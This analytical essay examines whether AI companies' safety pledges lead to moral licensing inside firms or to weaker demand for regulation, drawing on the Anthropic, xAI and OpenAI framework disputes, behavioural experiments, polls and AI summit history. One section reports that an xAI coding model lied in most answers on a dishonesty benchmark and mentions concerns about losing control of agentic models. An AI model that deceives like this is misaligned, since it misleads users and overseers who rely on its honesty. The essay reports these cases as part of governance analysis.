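In 2023 Anthropic had also written that another company's dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose a catastrophic risk.

The starting point matters, as the example of the two labs in the fourth section shows. Each lab earned $100 million if both tested and $80 million if both released. If both had a clause like the one in Anthropic's second version, both would begin by testing, neither would have grounds to stop, and each would earn $100 million. If both followed the third version, each would wait for the other to test first, and they would stay at $80 million. If one lab followed either version and its rival always released immediately, both would end up releasing. The change from the second version to the third therefore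 does the most harm if rivals would have been willing to hold back on the same condition.

Karnofsky doubts that they would. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Conditional promises also require each company to know what its rivals are doing, and he says Anthropic finds it very hard to learn how well others protect their models. In the third version, Anthropic committed to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. An improvement could therefore spread from one company to another if it is cheap, but probably not if it is expensive.

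The wording of these clauses also affects how easily staff could excuse a lapse. Under the moral credentials account, licensing works only if people see what they are doing as innocent. METR's suggested clause would make that difficult, because the company would have to announce that its work was unsafe before continuing.

### Rules that companies read narrowly

Other companies kept their rules but decided that a particular model fell outside them. Gallagher describes an unusually clear case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably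 greater when it can carry out tasks itself. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the test.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company had no robust test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

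Both companies argued that an apparent lapse was not a lapse, as the credentials account would predict. But a company in a hurry would give the same reasons whether or not its earlier promise had made anyone feel virtuous. If licensing were the cause, xAI would also have held back its coding model had it never published the rule, which seems unlikely.

The xAI case also suggests that a precise promise is not enough to secure compliance. A limit of 50% is about as precise as a safety rule can be, yet the company still argued about which models it covered. The second model's score of 49% suggests that the limit may have had some influence, but a company can lower a test score without making its model more honest in general.

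### Promises and incidents in 2026

In 2026 both promises and accidents gave companies reasons to slow down. Altman attributed OpenAI's pause in training to the Hugging Face break-in, and the promises and appeals do not explain it. The pause cannot have been a response to Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, which came later. In July, lab employees issued a statement asking the government to act, but it did not commit any company to a pause.

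Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards show that a promise can lead a company to work harder on safety even when no accident has happened. Anthropic introduced them when it could no longer rule out a danger it had described in advance, although it had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, could hardly ignore the break-in.

Earlier promises might still have affected how OpenAI responded, for example by giving staff an argument for a longer pause. A fair test would compare how companies with and without such promises respond to similar accidents. It could also track how long the extra effort lasts. Effort caused by an accident should fade as attention moves elsewhere, whereas effort that comes from a specific promise should last at least until the company does what it promised. Amodei's follow-up essay in November listed steps that Anthropic had taken, but a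 company's own list, published two months after the first essay, can't show how long the effort will last.

### Looking for licensing in people's own words

None of the executives and employees in these accounts cites an earlier pledge as a reason for the company to do no more. Leike left OpenAI complaining that it did too little for safety. Altman and Brockman answered that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. At Anthropic, Karnofsky argued for removing the pause because he thought it was distorting the company's work, and presented the new policy as a better way to reduce risk.

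The closest thing to testimony is an account from a critic who commented on Karnofsky's post. The critic believed Anthropic had promised not to advance AI capabilities, and repeatedly complained to employees that it was doing so. By the critic's account, employees in almost every conversation disputed that Anthropic had made such a firm promise and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as its real commitment. If so, the good act of adopting the policy would have helped make the doubtful act of building more powerful models look acceptable.

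This account is one critic's recollection of private conversations, and the critic was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The employees also reportedly told the critic to hold Anthropic to the policy's thresholds, which suggests they did not think the policy had already served its purpose. The account would be evidence of moral licensing only if Anthropic would have built its models more slowly without the policy, which the critic does not claim.

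The lack of testimony is only weak evidence against licensing. Few executives would publicly admit to feeling that they had done enough. Under the credentials account, they would sincerely give a technical reason instead, perhaps that a rule was never meant for coding models. Records from the time of a decision, such as the messages in which OpenAI's managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, would be better evidence than later explanations. Kahn's sources described the refusals but not the reasons the managers gave.

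## Whether pledges make governments and the public ask for less

A pledge may lead people outside an AI company to relax even if nobody inside it does. Voters may decide that somebody is dealing with the problem, campaigners may move on to another cause, and a minister may drop a bill. This would be preemption rather than moral licensing, because the people who relax have done nothing good themselves. Preemption could do more damage than licensing, since a law also covers companies that would never sign a pledge.

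Firm A from the first section shows how preemption can cancel a pledge's benefit. It would have spent $70 million on safety without signing, and it spent $75 million after signing. Suppose legislators are considering a law that would force it to spend $90 million, and that before anyone signs, the law has an even chance of passing. Without the pledge, the firm's expected spending is $80 million, halfway between 70 and 90. With the pledge, it is

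90 × p + 75 × (1 − p)

where *p* is the chance that the law still passes. The total falls below 80 once *p* drops below one third. If the pledge cuts the law's chances from 50% to 25%, expected spending falls to about $79 million, even though the pledge made the firm try harder.

The result depends on how likely the law was to pass without the pledge. If it had only a 10% chance, expected spending would be $72 million without the pledge and at least $75 million with it, even if the pledge left the law no chance of passing. Campaigners often have this situation in mind when they ask companies for promises. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that many American activists turned to companies because they found federal legislation slow and easy to block.

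### Voluntary programmes and demand for stricter rules

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested how people who press for regulation respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Their article, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (*American Political Science Review*, 2018), describes experiments on voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Monin also ran the Princeton experiments on moral licensing.

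Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The results for activists and officials are more worrying, because both might be expected to notice when a programme falls well short of what a law would require, and officials help decide whether there will be a law.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A single company therefore gains limited protection from regulation by acting alone, and has a reason to recruit its rivals. In Hong and colleagues' model, a pledge that everyone signs produces no moral licensing. Campaigners who persuade the last few AI developers to sign may therefore reduce the risk of licensing but also weaken demand for a law.

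People also respond to how believable a promise is. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, which was holding a referendum on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. If a credible initiative is also effective, some of this loss is reasonable because there is less left for a law to do, but the loss is dangerous when a promise only looks credible.

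Exposing hollow pledges may not restore public support for regulation. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, studied how 2,112 people reacted to accusations that companies' environmental claims were hollow. The accusations changed people's opinions of the companies but only modestly changed their views on policy. Kolcava concludes that short-run swings in public support for regulation are unlikely to keep companies in line.

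In two studies of their own, Dana and Nadler found that when a company announces it is adopting a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, support for a law requiring that practice can increase rather than fall. The effect differed with people's political orientation. People might conclude from the announcement that a law is no longer necessary, or they might realise for the first time that the issue deserves one.

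The two findings may be compatible because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the company was already doing. They say Malhotra and colleagues asked about measures that go much further than a modest voluntary programme, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Voluntary action could make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass one that exceeds it. Nobody has tested this directly, and the samples also differed politically, which could matter. If this explanation is right, a promise to publish a safety framework helps a bill that requires frameworks and hurts a bill in which the state sets the safety standards itself.

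### Small steps and carbon taxes

Research on climate policy helps explain why people ask for less. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan encouraged its citizens to save electricity. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that those who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and more likely to think that individual action mattered more than government action.

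A checklist with only one very easy action made no difference. But people who ticked a box agreeing that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who cared most about the environment. Ticking that box resembles signing a one-sentence statement on AI risk, since both express a concern without requiring any action.

Werfel thinks the checklist made people feel that they had done enough. He also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, but Kubota reports that the result was inconclusive. Perceived progress, as in Susewind and Hoelzl's experiments, therefore fits better than moral credit as an explanation. Werfel's respondents are also more like the companies that sign pledges than the public that watches them, because they had done the good deeds themselves and would have had to pay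 the tax.

Other researchers ran six experiments in which the small step was a mild government policy, a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Respondents decided whether to introduce a carbon tax, some with the nudge also available and some without it. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but in different orders.

| Experiment | Support for the tax on its own, or considered first | Support with the nudge available, or considered first |
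|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Nudge about retirement saving instead of energy | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge considered before the tax | 61% | 43% |
| Same, among graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Nudge considered first, with a note on how little it would achieve | 70% | 72% |

The drop in the repeat experiment fell just short of statistical significance, but the average effect across all the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations. The retirement row shows that an easy alternative reduced support for the tax only if it addressed the same problem, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. The policy graduates were no more resistant to the effect than anyone else, although over half had held a job in which they influenced policy.

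The last row is the most useful for anyone announcing a pledge. When respondents considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax. Telling them how little the nudge would achieve raised this to 72% and left support for the nudge about the same. A government could therefore welcome an AI pledge and list in the same announcement what the pledge leaves undone. The newsletter reader in the third section recommended something similar, and the evidence for it is better here than in the research on how signers see their own progress.

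Climate experiments differ on whether attention to individual action reduces support for policy. In Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, information about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in farming among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. But *Moderating spillover* finds that reflecting on one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that individuals rather than industry would bear the policy's costs.

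That condition matters for AI. Voters pay a carbon tax directly, so they have a reason to welcome an easier substitute. AI developers would pay most of the immediate cost of a law on frontier models, so an ordinary voter has less reason to welcome a pledge in its place. Officials do have a reason to prefer a pledge, because a minister who proposes such a law has to fight the industry over it, and a voluntary agreement lets her avoid that.

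### What the public thinks of AI companies regulating themselves

Nobody appears to have shown people an AI pledge and then measured their support for an AI law. The closest experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected respondents' choices.

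People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation. Their preference for government regulation over self-regulation by companies was only about a quarter as large. It appeared in only four of the seven countries: China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had little preference between the two.

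Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens want public rather than private control. In their data, many people also seem to care more about whether AI is safe than about who makes it safe. A pledge that convinced the public it would make AI safe could therefore weaken demand for a law, much as the credible initiatives did in Switzerland.

American opinion polls show a stronger preference for binding rules when respondents must choose between binding and voluntary ones. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Forced choices like this one tend to exaggerate how firmly people hold a view, and the institute, which campaigns for regulation, chose the wording.

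Many Americans also doubt the companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies propose were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives counted equally. The remaining third were not sure. If only credible promises reduce demand for regulation, this distrust should limit how much AI pledges reduce it, at least among voters.

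A pledge might also weaken support for regulation by raising trust in AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) finds that people who trust AI companies more are less supportive of regulation in most of its statistical models. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link. Even where the link exists, it may arise because people who dislike regulation in general are more willing to trust companies, so raising trust through a pledge would not necessarily change anyone's view of regulation.

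### Governments that sign human rights treaties

Governments also make promises, and people may then demand less of them. Hathaway (2002) made this argument about human rights in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, which compared the records of 166 countries. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than otherwise similar countries that had not. She suggested that ratifying lets a government express a commitment, which can relieve outside pressure for real change, so a repressive government may get some credit for reform without reforming.

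Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) also found in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* that ratification by itself did not improve governments' behavior and sometimes went with worse behavior. They called these treaties empty promises, but added that countries with closer ties to international campaign groups did better. Simmons (2009) was more favorable in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, finding that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens there had abuses to complain about and some freedom to complain, and could use the treaty in court or in protests.

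Selection makes all of these results hard to interpret, as von Stein showed for the IMF treaty, though here the bias may be in the opposite direction and make treaties look more harmful than they are. A government whose human rights record is getting worse may ratify a treaty because it needs something to show its critics, and its record would then decline after ratification even if the treaty had no effect. Ratification may also attract more monitors, who find previously unrecorded abuses.

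Simmons's explanation gives little reason to expect much from AI summit declarations, because no citizen could sue to enforce the Seoul Declaration's general language about cooperation, and few would protest over it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and 27 countries attended, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). It produced the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The organisers dropped "safety" from the title, calling the Paris meeting an "Action" summit and the New Delhi one an "Impact" summit. The American and British governments declined to sign the Paris declaration.

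The British record could be read as an example of licensing. Britain hosted the first summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks, but it did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised such regulation. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had not yet delivered it, and there was still no bill in September 2026.

The history before the summit makes that reading less convincing. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation of AI sufficient and recommended a voluntary code for companies. In 2021 the government published a strategy that continued to rely on existing regulators to oversee how people use AI. In a July 2022 policy paper, it told those regulators to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. Britain had therefore chosen light regulation well before it signed the Bletchley declaration, and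 the promise of a law came afterwards. The declaration may have increased demand for legislation in its first year, if it had any effect.

Ritchie and colleagues describe a government trying to reduce the risks of AI while using it for economic growth and better public services, which fits the interests view of why the bill then stalled. The promise of a bill, in effect another pledge, may also have made delay easier. A party that has promised a law can tell campaigners that it is coming, which gives them less to attack than a refusal would.

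The European Union, which also signed at Seoul, now has binding rules for the most capable models. But it was already planning AI regulation in a February 2020 white paper, more than three years before Bletchley. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after hosting the second summit, and that timing is consistent with the summit having helped. The United States signed at both Bletchley and Seoul and has no federal law on frontier models.

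Governments that signed the same declarations thus went in very different directions, and most were already heading that way before they signed. The declarations cannot explain these differences, because all of these governments signed them. Few governments with a large stake in AI stayed away from Bletchley, so there is no good comparison group. The British and American refusals to sign in Paris do not help much either, because both governments had other reasons to avoid new rules, and a government that wants to avoid them is also more likely to refuse to sign.

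### The White House accord

The view that pledges do no harm to legislation is harder to defend for the White House accord of September 2026. The accord covers much of the leading American AI industry, and Malhotra and colleagues found that demand for strict rules dropped most when a whole industry joined. The Swiss experiment suggests a smaller effect, because a promise worded so weakly is not very credible. Nobody has published evidence on which effect the accord has had on voters.

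The accord could hardly have made the White House less willing to impose binding rules, since it had recommended overriding state AI laws six months earlier. But the White House could still use the accord to persuade others, for example by telling members of Congress that the companies now have outside auditors.

New York's enforcement unit and California's recommendations for further legislation both appeared about seven weeks after the accord was signed. This work probably began before the accord, so it shows only that the accord did not stop efforts already under way. The companies have promised to set standards at their regular meetings. Specific standards could strengthen the case for a law by giving legislators something to copy, but if the standards are vague, companies could cite the meetings as a reason to delay one.

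### Laws and requests for laws after the pledges

California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier models after the White House and Seoul commitments. If pledges usually persuaded legislators that the problem was solved, this should not have happened in three large states within about two years.

But these laws fit the idea that voluntary action makes it easier to pass a law requiring the same thing and harder to pass one requiring more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly turn existing promises about frameworks into legal requirements. Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond the Seoul text, but none of the three laws lets the state set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. Comparing states cannot show what legislators would have done without the pledges, because every state legislature knew of them.

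Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that a regulator with some freedom over enforcement may demand higher standards from a company that has shown it can meet them. California's November recommendations could be an early example, but they could equally be a response to the accidents of that summer.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, although it had signed both sets of earlier commitments. This suggests that its pledges were not meant only to prevent regulation, but its interests may also have changed since it signed them. Once several states have passed their own laws, a company without a national rule faces different rules in each state rather than no rules, and Congress could use a national law to override the stricter ones. A company that already pays for safety work may also want its rivals to pay for it. Dana and Nadler mention the theory that firms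 voluntarily adopt expensive standards to trigger tougher regulation and raise their competitors' costs.

Legislators can use a company's request for regulation whatever motive the company had. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators include companies' endorsements when they explain a bill to the public. A senator who wants compulsory testing can now quote OpenAI, a leading developer, in favour of compulsory rules, and if OpenAI opposed her bill, it would have to explain why.
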